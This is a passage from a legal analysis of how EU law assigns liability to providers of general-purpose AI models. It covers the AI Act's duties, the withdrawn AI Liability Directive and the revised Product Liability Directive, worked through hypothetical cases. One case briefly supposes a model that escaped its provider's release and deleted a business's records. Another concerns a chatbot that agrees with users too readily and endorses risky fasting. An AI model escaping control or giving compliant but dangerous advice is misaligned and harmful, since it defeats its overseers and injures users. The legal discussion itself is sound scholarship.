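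Damage to professional property and financial loss are probably the most important items on the list for model providers. The wholesaler in Case B has suffered both.

The 2022 proposal already allowed claims by any type of victim for any damage that national law compensates, so Hacker's list adds less than it seems to. The list mainly shows why a second law was necessary alongside product liability.

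Hacker wanted the text to state clearly that the directive applied to discrimination. Czechia asked how this would work with EU equality law, which already shifts part of the burden of proof to the defendant. Environmental harm fits the scheme worst, because an individual claimant would have to show a personal loss from a model's electricity or water use and trace it to a breach by one provider. A presumption about the model's output would not help with that.

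### The mix of fault-based and strict liability

Hacker also discussed combining the two forms of liability, using a distinction from his 2022 paper. Some AI systems, such as medical AI and autonomous vehicles, should not harm anyone when they work properly. Others disadvantage people even when they work as intended. For example, a credit scoring system gives some applicants low scores, and a recruitment tool rejects most candidates. Strict liability suits the first group because an injury is a sign that something went wrong. For the second group, it could make a company pay every disappointed applicant, so Hacker preferred rebuttable presumptions.

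General-purpose models do not fit neatly into either group, since the same model can advise patients and rank job applicants. The classification would have to depend on the use that led to the harm. In Case A, that would favour strict liability, because a wellbeing chatbot is not meant to harm its users.

The study recommended stricter rules for systems that the AI Act bans, such as those used for certain forms of manipulation. Either the claimant would have had to prove only that the system caused the damage, or the court would have applied presumptions of fault and causation that the defendant could not rebut.

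The study did not settle how far strict liability should extend beyond banned systems. Hacker expected it to simplify compensation and make companies bear the costs of the harm they cause, but also saw a risk that it would hinder innovation, especially in small companies, and encourage abusive lawsuits over non-material harm. MediaLaws criticized the study for naming the competing interests without proposing how to balance them. McCann FitzGerald presented strict liability for high-risk systems as a firm recommendation, but Inside Privacy reported that Hacker wanted a further assessment first. Inside Privacy's account fits better with the official abstract, which says only that the study "discusses" the mixed model. Bertolini's later study for Parliament, from July 2025, did call for strict liability for high-risk systems, according to Inside Privacy's *European Parliament Study Recommends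 Strict Liability Regime for High-Risk AI Systems*.

The 2024 study also proposed rules on how companies along the supply chain should share the cost of compensation.

### Opposition from member states

Many governments did not want the original proposal, let alone a broader one. According to France, a majority of member states had already expressed major reservations about continuing the negotiations in May 2024, four months before the study appeared. (The Inside Privacy post on the study states that Parliament and the Council had informally agreed on the text in December 2023. That agreement appears to have concerned the Product Liability Directive. Noerr described the AI liability proposal in September 2024 as still at the beginning of the formal procedure.)

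Denmark argued against the study. It wanted the directive to cover only high-risk systems, and feared that broader presumptions would push suppliers of less risky products to pay for high-risk safeguards that the AI Act does not require of them. This is a serious objection to the "high-impact" category, which was supposed to affect compensation without adding safety duties, because companies do take precautions to avoid lawsuits. But liability is partly meant to encourage extra precaution when a product can cause serious harm, and Denmark did not show that the extra cost would be disproportionate.

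Czechia considered it too early to judge the rules without any experience of such cases, and worried that new fault-based rules might overshadow national strict liability rules that already treat victims better. France saw no need for AI-specific rules, because its courts can already order disclosure before a lawsuit and presume causation. It also pointed out that the proposal did not cover providers of systemic-risk models, and suggested considering a presumption for breaches of Article 55. Hacker wanted to extend the proposal to fill this gap, but France saw the gap as another reason to question the proposal.

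Bertuzzi (2024) reported in *Low bar for causal link in AI-related damage claims on the table* that the Hungarian draft was an attempt to revive interest in the proposal while France led efforts to stop it. The draft did not win over the opponents. At a meeting on 11 November, several governments again questioned the directive's value, according to MLex's *EU countries voice opposition to draft European AI Liability Directive*.

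Parliament was also divided. Kosma Złotowski, who drafted the internal market committee's opinion, rejected the text and wanted to see the full effects of the Product Liability Directive first, according to Agence Europe's *Directive on AI liability still a long way from achieving unanimity*. Parliament's file history shows that the legal affairs committee held a hearing on the proposal and the study on 30 January 2025. Twelve days later, the Commission announced that it intended to withdraw the proposal.

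## Whether breaching the AI Act counts as fault

Since the Commission withdrew the 2022 proposal, claimants have had to prove a model provider's fault under national law, without the presumption that the 2024 study proposed for breaches of Article 55. A claimant's lawyer will probably look first to the AI Act, because it gives model providers specific duties. A court may treat a breach of one of those duties as fault in itself, or it may treat the duty only as evidence of how a careful provider would have behaved.

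In many countries, breaking a rule can by itself count as fault only if the rule has a protective purpose, that is, if lawmakers wrote it to protect people like the claimant from the kind of harm they suffered. Suppose a law requires shops to close at eight so that staff can rest, and a customer slips in a shop that is still open at nine. The customer would not have fallen if the shop had closed on time, but the breach would not by itself count as fault in the customer's claim, because the law was not meant to prevent falls.

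### The protective-purpose test in national law

The 2022 proposal applied a version of this test to its presumption of causation but otherwise left the definition of fault to national laws, which differ considerably.

In Germany, section 823(2) of the Civil Code makes anyone who breaches a "protective law" liable for the resulting damage. According to Wolters Kluwer's *The AI Act provisions relating to copyright*, the Federal Court of Justice treats a rule as protective only if it serves at least partly to protect individuals against the violation of a specific legal interest. Liability for breaching the rule must also fit the overall system of liability.

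German law also allows a claim that does not depend on this test. Section 823(1) covers negligent injury to a person's body, health or property, so the user who broke a hip in Case A could rely on it and cite the AI Act only as evidence of carelessness. Section 823(2) matters most for purely financial losses, which section 823(1) does not cover.

German courts have developed general duties of care under section 823(1) for anyone who creates a source of danger. Feng's *Liability of Generative AI for Outputs* applies these duties to outputs that infringe copyright or personality rights, and argues that their extent depends crucially on what the provider knew. If a court took the same approach to dangerous advice, the provider's test results would be central to Case A.

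Dutch law applies the protective-purpose test, known there as relativity, to every kind of fault. Under Article 6:163 of the Dutch Civil Code, a wrongdoer owes no compensation if the breached rule does not serve to protect against the claimant's damage. The Dutch Supreme Court applied this strictly in the *Duwbak Linda* case of 2004, where inspectors had approved a barge that later capsized and damaged other people's property. The court held that the inspection rules served the general safety of shipping and did not protect an individual owner's property. A Dutch claimant who fails this test can still argue that the same conduct breached an unwritten duty of care, and the court may take the breach of the written rule into account.

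Of the three, French law is the most favourable to claimants. Articles 1240 and 1241 of the French Civil Code require anyone whose fault or negligence harms another person to repair the damage, and breaking a legal rule is generally a fault. French law has no general protective-purpose test. The claimant still has to prove that the breach caused the damage, so disputes about the AI Act would mostly be about causation.

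The user in Case A would therefore have a different claim after a fall in Lyon than after one in Cologne.

### Whom each duty protects

The law firm Hannes Snellman's *Chapter V* reproduces the text of Articles 53 and 55 with the recitals, which courts use to work out a rule's purpose.

Article 53(1)(a) requires providers to keep technical documentation for the AI Office and national authorities, which can request it to do their work. Missing documentation does not by itself injure anyone. In recital 25 of the 2022 proposal, the Commission gave failure to file documents as an example of a breach unlikely to have influenced an AI system's output.

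The duty to inform integrators, in Article 53(1)(b), most obviously protects the integrators themselves. But recital 101 mentions their duties under "other regulations" as well as the AI Act, which can include consumer safety rules. A user can therefore argue that integrators are meant to receive the information so that they can keep their customers safe.

Providers of free, open-source models are exempt from both these documentation duties unless the model has systemic risk. The duties are also narrower than some commentary suggests. Article 53 does not contain the words "foreseeable unintended outcomes", although *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) states that it requires providers to document them. Such documentation would have been very useful to the user in Case A.

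**Copyright.** Article 53 requires a provider to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and to publish a summary of its training content. Of the duties in that article, these two most clearly protect individuals. Recital 107 says the summary should help copyright holders and others with legitimate interests enforce their rights. Wolters Kluwer concludes that rights holders should be able to sue under section 823(2) for breaches of either duty. Neither duty helps someone claim for physical injury, because both concern the unauthorised use of protected works.

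The duties under Article 55 to evaluate models and mitigate risks deal most directly with whether a model is safe. It is disputed whether they protect individuals or only the public as a whole.

**Incident reporting.** The Act's definition of a serious incident includes a person's death and serious harm to a person's health, so the reporting duty clearly covers injuries to individuals. But reporting an injury can only help later victims, so someone hurt after the provider had concealed several similar injuries would have a much better argument than the first person hurt.

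On the cybersecurity duty, recital 115 mentions accidental leaks, unauthorised releases, theft and the circumvention of safety measures. The likely victims are the developer and people attacked with a stolen or leaked model, rather than ordinary users who receive bad answers.

### Two cases on EU safety law

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) has considered whether safety rules protect individuals in two other fields, medical devices and cars.

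Elisabeth Schmitt had received breast implants from a French manufacturer that used industrial silicone and later became insolvent. She sued TÜV Rheinland, the private body that had inspected the manufacturer's quality system under the EU's Medical Devices Directive. A German appeal court rejected the claim, partly because it thought the inspections were not meant to protect patients, according to Taylor Wessing's *Notified Bodies potentially liable to end users of medical devices rules CJEU*.

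In 2017, the CJEU disagreed about the purpose and held that the inspection body's involvement serves to protect the people who end up with the devices. But it left the conditions for liability to national law, as long as national courts do not treat such claims worse than similar domestic ones or make them practically impossible. Taylor Wessing (2017) notes that the court referred to its earlier *Paul* judgment, which concerned people who had lost savings in a failed German bank. In that case, the CJEU had refused to infer a right to compensation from the supervisory authority's duties just because EU banking law aimed, among other things, to protect depositors.

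Schmitt eventually lost because the German courts found that TÜV Rheinland had not breached its duties. But in 2020, in another case about the same implants, the Federal Court of Justice accepted that the inspection rules are protective laws under section 823(2).

The CJEU went further in *QB v Mercedes-Benz*, where the buyer of a Mercedes sued the manufacturer because the car's software made the exhaust cleaning less effective in cold weather. Emission limits protect everyone's air, and German courts had not accepted that they also protect a car buyer's financial interests. The CJEU's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-100/21* (2023) held that EU law protects the individual buyer as well as the public, and that the buyer has a right to compensation if the unlawful software caused damage.

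The CJEU relied mainly on the certificate that manufacturers must give each buyer, which confirms that the car met all the legal requirements when it was made. The court reasoned that this certificate protects the buyer against a manufacturer that sells cars that do not comply. The certificate created a direct link between the buyer and the manufacturer, even if the buyer had bought the car from someone else. Wolters Kluwer points out that the CJEU has not made clear what else could create such a link.

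*QB* helps claimants by showing that a rule with a public aim can also protect individuals. After *Schmitt*, however, a claimant cannot assume that a rule meant to protect them also entitles them to damages under EU law.

### Whether the systemic-risk duties protect individuals

A model provider could use the definition of systemic risk to argue that Article 55 protects only the public at large. The Future of Life Institute's *Recital 111* page quotes the definition, which covers risks specific to the most capable models, with a significant impact on the EU market because of their reach or their effects on matters such as public health, safety or society as a whole, and able to spread "at scale across the value chain". It describes large numbers of people and does not single out any group that a court could treat as the protected class.

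The Act's enforcement system also supports the provider. The European Commission supervises model providers, and its *AI Act complaints tool* does not accept complaints from the public about breaches of Articles 53 to 55. Integrators can complain through a separate Commission channel. If lawmakers did not give injured users even a right to complain about these breaches, they probably did not intend to give them a right to damages. The provider would also argue that it has no direct link to the user, because it gives the user nothing like the certificate in *QB*.

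The user can reply that public health consists of individual people's health. Recital 5 of the AI Act expressly mentions physical and psychological harm. German law does not require a rule to protect individuals exclusively, or even mainly, and the purpose of the exhaust limits in *QB* was at least as public as that of Article 55.

The exclusion from the complaints procedure can also support the user's side. In *Muñoz*, a 2002 case about quality standards for grapes, the CJEU accepted that private lawsuits can make EU rules more effective alongside public enforcement. That reasoning is stronger when the public authority has few resources. According to Stan, the AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when the Office's enforcement powers were about to begin. Many of the most demanding duties also rest on providers' own declarations, according to an open letter to EU leaders reported in *The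 EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

The user has the better argument about purpose, and the provider about the missing link. A German court deciding the question under section 823(2) would probably need to ask the CJEU, and the result is hard to predict.

The answer would depend largely on the kind of harm. If a model helped someone make a pathogen that infected thousands of people, each of them would have suffered exactly the harm that the provider had to mitigate, and it would be odd to deny them protection because they were so numerous. In Case A, by contrast, it is doubtful whether the risk is even systemic.

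### The Code of Practice as a standard of care

Article 55 does not specify how many tests are enough or who in the company must act on a bad result. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives more detail in chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Until there is a European harmonised standard, a provider can rely on the Code to show compliance with Articles 53 and 55. A provider that does not follow the Code must show the Commission another adequate way of complying.

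The Code is voluntary, so breaking it is not automatically a breach of the Act, let alone a civil fault. But judges in negligence cases often look at industry standards to decide what a careful company would have done, and they could use the Code this way.

One example is Commitment 8, which requires signatories to assign responsibility within the company for overseeing systemic risks, owning them, providing support and monitoring, and checking that the controls work. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains how to interpret these requirements, compares them with good practice in other safety-critical industries, and includes a detailed checklist. The report is not binding, but a claimant could show a judge the checklist and ask who at the company was responsible for a flaw that its testers had found.

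Signing the Code proves that a provider publicly accepted its measures, though not that it carried them out. A provider that signed would find it hard to argue that a measure it skipped was unknown or impractical. Even full compliance may not be a complete defence, because the safety chapter concerns systemic risks and a court may also expect precautions against more ordinary dangers. EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026) lists large-scale harms including chemical and biological incidents, loss of control and harmful manipulation, and bad dietary advice does not obviously belong among them.

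Refusing to sign the Code of Practice proves very little, since the Act allows other ways of complying. Meta declined to sign in 2025, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. A claimant could still ask what a company that refused did instead. If the company has no procedure comparable to the one in the Code and its main competitors do, that is much better evidence of carelessness than the refusal to sign.

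### What the AI Office can do, and what a fine would prove

Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has had the power to evaluate models, impose fines, demand documents and information, and require providers to correct breaches or reduce systemic risks. Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said in September that the Office could also restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

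The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the detailed procedure. An evaluation can include access to source code, the model's trained parameters and everything the provider's own employees can see. In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings if there is a risk of serious damage and the evidence at first sight points to a breach.

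The European Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the Commission's *Article 101* page. The limit would be €300 million for a company with a turnover of €10 billion and €15 million for one with a turnover of €100 million. The Commission can also fine a provider for withholding information, refusing access to a model or ignoring a required measure, but victims do not receive the money from any of these fines.

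A claimant may have to wait if the model is older. According to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*, the AI Office's powers over models on the market before August 2025 start only in August 2027.

A fine for failing to mitigate a risk would help a claimant considerably, because the Commission can impose one only if the provider acted intentionally or negligently. That is close to what a claimant must prove in a fault-based claim. But the Commission's finding would concern the provider's duty under the Act, and the claimant would still have to show that this duty protected them and that the breach caused their injury. A fine for ignoring a request for documents would be even weaker evidence about the model's safety.

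It is also unclear whether a civil court would have to accept the Commission's finding. In competition law, EU legislation prevents national courts from contradicting a Commission decision about the same conduct, and a 2014 directive gives victims some access to evidence in the authorities' files. The AI Act contains neither rule. However, the CJEU required national courts to follow the Commission's competition decisions in *Masterfoods* (2000), before that legislation existed, so a claimant could argue that they must also follow its decisions under the AI Act. Even a court that rejected this argument would probably treat a reasoned decision as strong evidence.

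The claimant would not be able to see the file behind the decision. Under the 2026 procedural rules, only the provider has a right of access, and it may use documents obtained through that access only in proceedings about the AI Act that are connected to the case. The Commission must also keep business secrets confidential. However, the provider would still have its own test reports. If the Commission publishes even a redacted decision, a claimant could use it to identify the relevant reports and, where national law allows, ask a national court to order the provider to produce them.

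The Commission can also accept binding commitments from a provider instead of pursuing a case to a fine. This may solve the safety problem sooner, but it leaves a claimant without a finding of breach to rely on.

### Which breaches would help in Case A

Suppose, as before, that the provider knew from its tests that the model tended to endorse risky diets and released it without a fix or a warning. Suppose also that the AI Act's duties already applied to the model.

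The easiest breach to use would be the failure to inform the integrator under Article 53(1)(b). The wellbeing company can show that the documentation it received contains no warning about this limitation. An expert could give the model similar instructions and see whether the problem appears, although proving that the provider knew about it would still require its test results or a witness. The user would not have to show that the risk was systemic. If the provider discovered the flaw only after release, it would still have had to update the documentation.

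In France, the missing warning could itself be the fault. In Germany, the user would do better to present the missing warning as negligence under section 823(1), because Article 53(1)(b) may protect only integrators. A Dutch claimant could similarly rely on an unwritten duty to warn. The provider might answer that its documentation contained everything on the Act's minimum list, but Article 53(1)(b) separately requires the documentation to give integrators a good understanding of the model's limitations.

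The failure to mitigate the flaw is closer to what the provider did wrong, but it is harder to use because the user has to show both a systemic risk and, in Germany and the Netherlands, a protective purpose. Incident reporting would be relevant only if other users had already been seriously hurt and the provider had not reported it.

The copyright and cybersecurity duties would be the hardest for the user to rely on, since neither has any connection with dangerous advice. A claim based on incomplete technical documentation for the AI Office would be almost as difficult, even in France, because the user would have to explain how complete documentation would have prevented the fall.

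The user would also lose their best argument, that the provider breached Article 53(1)(b), if the provider had clearly warned the wellbeing company and the company had kept its instructions unchanged. Much of the blame would then shift to the company, which cannot pay.

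## Suing the model provider as a manufacturer

In Case A, a clear warning to the wellbeing company could defeat the user's negligence claim against the model provider, but it would matter less in a strict liability claim. The revised Product Liability Directive would apply to that claim if the chatbot and the model inside it both reached the market in 2027.

The wellbeing company is clearly a manufacturer, because it developed the chatbot and sells it under its own name. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) makes the same point about companies that sell AI agents under their own brand. But the company has hardly any money, so the user has to show that the model provider is a manufacturer too.

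### Whether the model is a product or a component

Recital 13 of the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) treats providers of AI systems as manufacturers but does not mention providers of models. Rodríguez de Las Heras Ballell therefore found it uncertain whether the directive covers general-purpose models, but Hacker and Holweg assume in *The regulation of fine-tuning* that it does.

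Hacker and Holweg probably have the better reading. Recital 13 lists AI systems alongside operating systems and apps as examples of software, and a running model is a computer program. A downloadable file of trained parameters is a harder case because it resembles data, and the recital excludes "the mere source code of software". The AI Act helps little here because, as *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) points out, it never clearly defines a model.

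In Case A, the user can avoid this question by treating the model as a component of the chatbot. A component is any tangible or intangible item integrated into or connected to a product. It can also be a "related service", meaning a digital service the product needs to perform at least one of its functions. The chatbot cannot answer without the model, so API access to the model is a component even if a court regards it as a service.

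Under Article 8, the manufacturer of a component is liable if the component was defective, made the whole product defective, and became part of the product within the product manufacturer's control. This last condition is met if the product manufacturer connects the component itself, or authorises or consents to the connection. Here, the wellbeing company connected the model to its chatbot itself. The wellbeing company remains liable, and the user can sue it, the model provider, or both.

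The result could differ for a note-taking app that lets users connect any model. Under recital 18, a manufacturer does not consent to a connection merely by making it technically possible. Someone harmed by the connected model could then sue the model provider only if the model is a product in its own right, which is uncertain.

The provider could also argue that the chatbot is a service, so there is no product that the model could be a component of. The European Law Institute's *Liability for Defective Software Under the New EU Product Liability Regime* (2026) proposes asking whether a company mainly gives users software as a tool or itself uses the software to deliver a service. It concludes that a companion chatbot for consumers "would clearly qualify as a product" under that test. The wellbeing chatbot is very similar. An online clinic whose therapists use a model to draft their replies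 would more likely be selling a service. The Institute says the developer of defective software used in the background could be liable even then, although the CJEU may have to decide whether software closely interwoven with a service can be judged separately.

### Whether harmful advice is only information

A more serious objection is that advice caused the user's fall, and under recital 13, information is not a product. The provider would rely on the CJEU's *Krone* judgment.

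The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-65/20 KRONE* (2021) held that a newspaper containing incorrect health advice was not a defective product. A columnist in a regional edition of the Austrian newspaper *Kronen-Zeitung* had recommended leaving grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, instead of minutes, to treat rheumatic pain. A reader who left it on her ankle for about three hours suffered a toxic skin reaction. The judges regarded the advice as a service and the newspaper as merely its medium. Because the advice did not concern the newspaper's presentation or use, it was not one of the product's inherent characteristics. The publisher, the printer and the author were therefore not strictly liable, although the reader could still bring a claim based on fault.

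The provider can argue that Case A is no different from a case against a newspaper, because in both someone read bad health advice and followed it. It would be strange to compensate a chatbot user for a sentence that would entitle a reader to nothing under the same law if it were printed in a newspaper.

But the chatbot does more than convey the advice, because it composes each answer from what the user has written. Its tendency to recommend fasting without asking about medication is a characteristic of the software that engineers can test and change. Under recital 13, software is covered because it can cause damage "through its execution", which describes Case A well. The directive also accepts that information can be part of a product, since recital 17 lists a continuous supply of traffic data to a navigation system as a related service.

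Bertuzzi (2024), in *OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic could face civil liability in EU*, adds that *Krone* concerned a finished product, not a component. This reply is weaker because a component's maker is liable only if the component made the finished product defective. The commentary *Product Liability for Information products* agrees with the result in *Krone* but not with all of the court's arguments.

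The user in Case A has the better argument, though the CJEU has not yet applied *Krone* to software. The provider would have a stronger case if the chatbot had only displayed someone else's article on fasting word for word, and a much weaker one if an AI agent had ordered the wrong medicine, because the agent would have acted instead of just giving information. Bloomberg Law's *EU's New Rules Clarify AI Liability for Consumer Damages* gives a chatbot that induces a user to self-harm as an example of what the new rules cover, which assumes that text can make software defective.

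### When a model is defective

Under Article 7, a product is defective if it does not provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. The test is objective, so a judge considers what the public at large is entitled to expect rather than what a particular user expected.

The judge must consider reasonably foreseeable use, which includes some misuse. The examples in recital 31 are a machine operator losing concentration and the behaviour of children. It is just as foreseeable that people who take medicine will ask a wellbeing chatbot about feeling sluggish without mentioning the medicine. The notice that the chatbot is not a doctor affects how the product is presented, but under the same recital, warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. For the same reason, the provider's warning to the wellbeing company would not be a complete answer to the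 claim.

Under Recital 32 of the final directive, a manufacturer that designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm this behaviour causes. Courts must also consider the effect of any ability to keep learning after release. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025), citing the numbering of an earlier draft, suggested that the maker of a therapeutic chatbot might escape liability if the chatbot unpredictably advised a patient to self-harm, but Recital 32 makes that unlikely.

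It is harder to say how safe the model should be than how safe the chatbot should be. Rodríguez de Las Heras Ballell argues that the test fits general-purpose models poorly, because it is hard to know which uses are foreseeable and what safety people expect when a model can do almost anything. That is a problem for unusual uses, but people ask conversational models health questions every day. Rodríguez de Las Heras Ballell supports a proposal by Novelli and colleagues to focus instead on how well the provider monitors unexpected outputs. Monitoring would be easier to assess, but this approach would bring strict liability closer to negligence, because the judge would examine the company's conduct as well as the product.

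Courts will also have to decide how many dangerous answers make a model defective, since no model is free of errors. If the model, with the wellbeing company's instructions, recommended an unsafe fast in one of every 20 relevant conversations, a court would probably find it defective. If it did so once in a million, the answer would be much less clear. An exploding glass bottle usually differs from the rest of its batch, but every copy of a model version is the same, so the user has to show that the design itself is not safe enough. Better results from a competitor's model could support this, but under Article 7(3) a better product's existence is not enough by itself.

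Because all copies of a model version are identical, proof that one is defective could help later claimants. Recital 30 allows a court to find a product defective without examining it individually if it belongs to the same production series as one already proven defective. A claimant could argue that the copies of a model version form such a series. The provider would probably reply that each integrator's instructions change how the model behaves.

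Under Article 10, the court presumes a defect if the claimant shows that the product breached a mandatory safety requirement intended to protect against the risk of the damage suffered, which is another version of the protective-purpose test. Bertuzzi suggested that a provider that fails to tell integrators about a model's relevant limitations might face this presumption. The claimant would first have to convince the court that a documentation duty in the AI Act is a product safety requirement meant to prevent injuries. A breach of the voluntary Code of Practice would not be enough.

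The court also presumes a defect if an obvious malfunction caused the damage. A model's advice to swallow fifty tablets might count as an obvious malfunction, but a plausible recommendation to fast probably would not.

### Which losses the user and the wholesaler can recover

The table applies Article 6, the directive's complete list of recoverable damage, to the two cases.

| Type of damage | Rule | Case A | Case B |
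|---|---|---|---|
| Death or personal injury | Covered, including medically recognised psychological harm | The broken hip | None |
| Damage to property | Covered, except the defective product itself and property used only for work | None | Any damaged equipment is used only for work |
| Loss or corruption of data | Covered only if the data are not used for work | None | The order records are used for work |
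| Purely financial loss | Not covered | None | Lost sales |

The user in Case A can claim the full €60,000, because damage includes treatment costs and lost earnings that result from an injury. Compensation for pain and suffering depends on national law. There is no upper limit, and the provider's terms cannot exclude its liability to the user. The directive also removes a €500 deductible for property damage (Januschewsky 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*).

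If the chatbot had only made the user anxious, the claim would fail unless the anxiety was a medically recognised condition. A user who lost savings by following the chatbot's investment advice would also have no claim, because purely financial loss is not covered, and the European Law Institute gives flawed investment software as an example of such loss.

Even if the wholesaler in Case B were a self-employed trader rather than a company, its claim would not be much stronger, because the deleted records were used for work and the lost sales are a purely financial loss. The rules for mixed use are stricter for data than for property. If a trader uses a laptop and a file for both home and work, damage to the laptop is covered, but loss of the file is not.

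Suppose the escaped model had also deleted family photographs that an employee kept on the wholesaler's computers. The employee could in principle claim the cost of restoring them, unless there was a free backup. The provider would answer that it had never released the model, which is a separate defence.

### The provider's defences

Article 11 lists circumstances in which a manufacturer is not liable, and the manufacturer has to prove them.

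The defence that nobody could have discovered the defect depends on the most advanced knowledge accessible anywhere, so the provider's own ignorance is irrelevant. In Case A, the defence fails if the provider's own tests found the flaw. Even without such test results, it would be difficult to argue, because researchers already know that models can agree with users too readily. A defect can be discoverable even if, as the provider might argue, nobody can explain how the model reaches a particular answer. A few hundred trial conversations might have revealed this one.

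If the provider runs the model on its own computers and can update it, the model remains within its control, so discoveries made after release count too. Some claimants may not face this defence, because Article 18 allows member states to keep existing national rules that exclude it, or to introduce new ones for specific types of product if the public interest justifies them.

The provider's most useful defence in Case A is probably one that applies only to component makers. The provider is not liable if the defect is attributable to the design of the finished product, or to instructions that the integrator gave the component's maker. The wellbeing company's standing instructions to the model are better understood as part of the chatbot's design than as instructions to the component's maker, which would be more like a carmaker's order for a brake of a certain size.

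The provider could run the same conversation with and without the instruction to be warm and encouraging. Hacker and Holweg recommend keeping the original version of a model for this kind of comparison. If the model recommends the fast in both tests, the defence fails. If it recommends the fast only with the instruction, the provider has a better argument but still might not win, because many integrators want a friendly chatbot, and a model that becomes dangerous when told to be encouraging is arguably defective itself. The provider's position would be much stronger if the company had told the model never to ask about illness or medication.

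Resolving such disputes requires knowing which company controls each part of the system. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes recording who controls each layer, so that whoever controls the layer that failed can be held liable. This record would identify the possible defendants, but the parties would still have to find out which layer failed.

The directive does not apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. If a university publishes a model for anyone to use and modify, and the wellbeing company builds a chatbot on it, the company, not the university, is liable for defects in the model. This exemption does not cover the provider in Case A because it sells access to its model.

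It is less certain how the directive would treat a company that releases a model for free to attract customers to its paid cloud service, because supplying something for free can still be a commercial activity under the directive. Recital 14 also describes open-source software as having openly shared source code and being free for users to use, change and redistribute. A model might not meet that description if the company publishes only the trained parameters or forbids some uses.

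The court can reduce or refuse compensation if the user was also at fault, for example by ignoring a doctor's clear warning not to fast. The integrator's mistakes do not reduce what the provider owes the user.

### When someone modifies the model

The wellbeing company in Case A wrote instructions but did not change the model. Many integrators also fine-tune a model, which means training it further on their own examples. Under Article 8(2), a company counts as a manufacturer of a product if it substantially modifies that product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it to others.

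Where product safety rules define a substantial modification, their definition applies. Otherwise, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer did not foresee in its first risk assessment, and if it also creates a new hazard, changes an existing one or increases the risk.

Hacker and Holweg want the same test to decide who becomes a new provider under the AI Act and who becomes a new manufacturer under the directive. The AI Office has suggested setting the threshold at one third of the computing power used to train the original model. Hacker and Holweg would also count smaller changes that significantly increase risk. In one of their examples, a company tunes a chatbot with human feedback but leaves out psychological warning signs, and the chatbot sometimes gives suicidal advice. They would normally treat that company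 as a new provider, and therefore as a manufacturer.

A single test would be simpler for companies, but the AI Act's definition of a substantial modification concerns AI systems and refers to their conformity assessment, which general-purpose models do not go through. A court might therefore prefer the directive's own test for models.

A substantial modification does not automatically release the original provider from liability. The provider has a defence if the dangerous tendency was probably absent when it released the model and the integrator's fine-tuning introduced it. If the tendency was already there, the provider can still be liable, and the integrator has a defence if it proves that the defect relates to a part it did not modify. That may be hard to prove for a neural network, because further training can affect the whole model.

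The provider loses the defence that the defect arose later if the modification was within its control, which includes modifications it authorises. Many providers let customers fine-tune models on the provider's own platform. A claimant could argue that the provider authorised those changes and is therefore liable for defects introduced by the customer's data. The ability to supply updates is another sign of control, so a provider that publishes a model for download and cannot update the copies would be in a better position, although a licence that permits modification might also count as authorisation. Scévole de Cazotte of the US Chamber of Commerce's Institute for Legal Reform told Bertuzzi that this concept of control ignores how software works, because companies deploy it in many ways and keep developing it. The objection is fair for customers' changes that the provider cannot see, but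 less convincing when the provider runs the modified model itself and can test it or switch it off.

### The starting date

Whether the revised directive or the 1985 one applies depends on whether the product was released before or after 9 December 2026. (Read literally, neither covers a product released on 9 December itself.)

Suppose the provider released the model in October 2026, the wellbeing company launched its chatbot in January 2027, and the user fell in June. The new directive covers the claim against the company, but it is less clear whether it covers a claim against the model provider. The user could argue that the defective product is the chatbot, which dates from 2027, and that the same rules govern liability for its components. The provider would reply that the model is itself a product, released in 2026.

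An update in March 2027 could determine whether the new directive applies. Under recital 40, a product counts as newly supplied when an update substantially modifies it. If the update let the model remember users' health problems and write daily diet plans, and this made dangerous advice more likely, the new directive would probably apply. The model would keep its 2026 date if the update only corrected spelling mistakes, or if it was a safety update that reduced the risk without creating a new hazard.

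Providers could try to limit this effect by describing many possible future changes in the first risk assessment, because a change foreseen in that assessment is not substantial where the directive's own test applies. A court should not accept a vague list, because a provider that has not considered a change in any detail has hardly assessed its risk.

The date matters because the 1985 directive does not expressly mention software and lacks the new rules that make claims easier to prove. A substantial modification also restarts the ten-year period after which claims normally expire.

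### Providers outside the EU and late national laws

If the model provider is based in the United States, the user can still sue it as a manufacturer, but enforcing a judgment there may be slow and expensive. The directive therefore also makes certain companies in the EU liable. One is the importer, which places a product or component from outside the EU on the EU market. A provider's European subsidiary might qualify as an importer if it supplies the model to European customers. The user would have to find out which company supplies it.

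The authorised representative may be easier to identify. Article 54 of the AI Act requires most model providers based outside the EU to appoint a representative in the EU before placing a model on the market there. The revised Product Liability Directive defines an authorised representative as anyone in the EU with a manufacturer's written mandate to carry out specified tasks, and recital 37 refers to representatives appointed under other EU legislation. The AI Act representative appears to fit that definition. If so, a company hired mainly to keep documents and answer the AI Office would be strictly liable for injuries. It might not have enough money to pay damages, so a claimant may want to check its finances before choosing whom to sue.

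If there is no importer or authorised representative, the claimant can sue a fulfilment service provider. The directive defines this as a business that handles goods, for example by storing and packing them, so this option will rarely help with a model supplied over the internet. A distributor can also become liable if no responsible company in the EU can be identified and the distributor fails to name one, or its own supplier, within a month of the claimant's request.

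All of this depends on national legislation, which member states must have in force by 9 December 2026. Austria was going to miss that deadline. According to Januschewsky, the consultation on its draft bill ended on 12 November, and the government had still not submitted a bill to parliament by 4 December.

If a country misses the deadline for writing the directive into national law, a claimant generally cannot enforce the directive against a private company. National courts must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as possible, but they cannot rewrite that law. A court could perhaps read "product" in an older national law to include software, but would find it harder to create a new rule on disclosing evidence. The claimant might be able to seek compensation from the state for the delay, but that would require a separate lawsuit.

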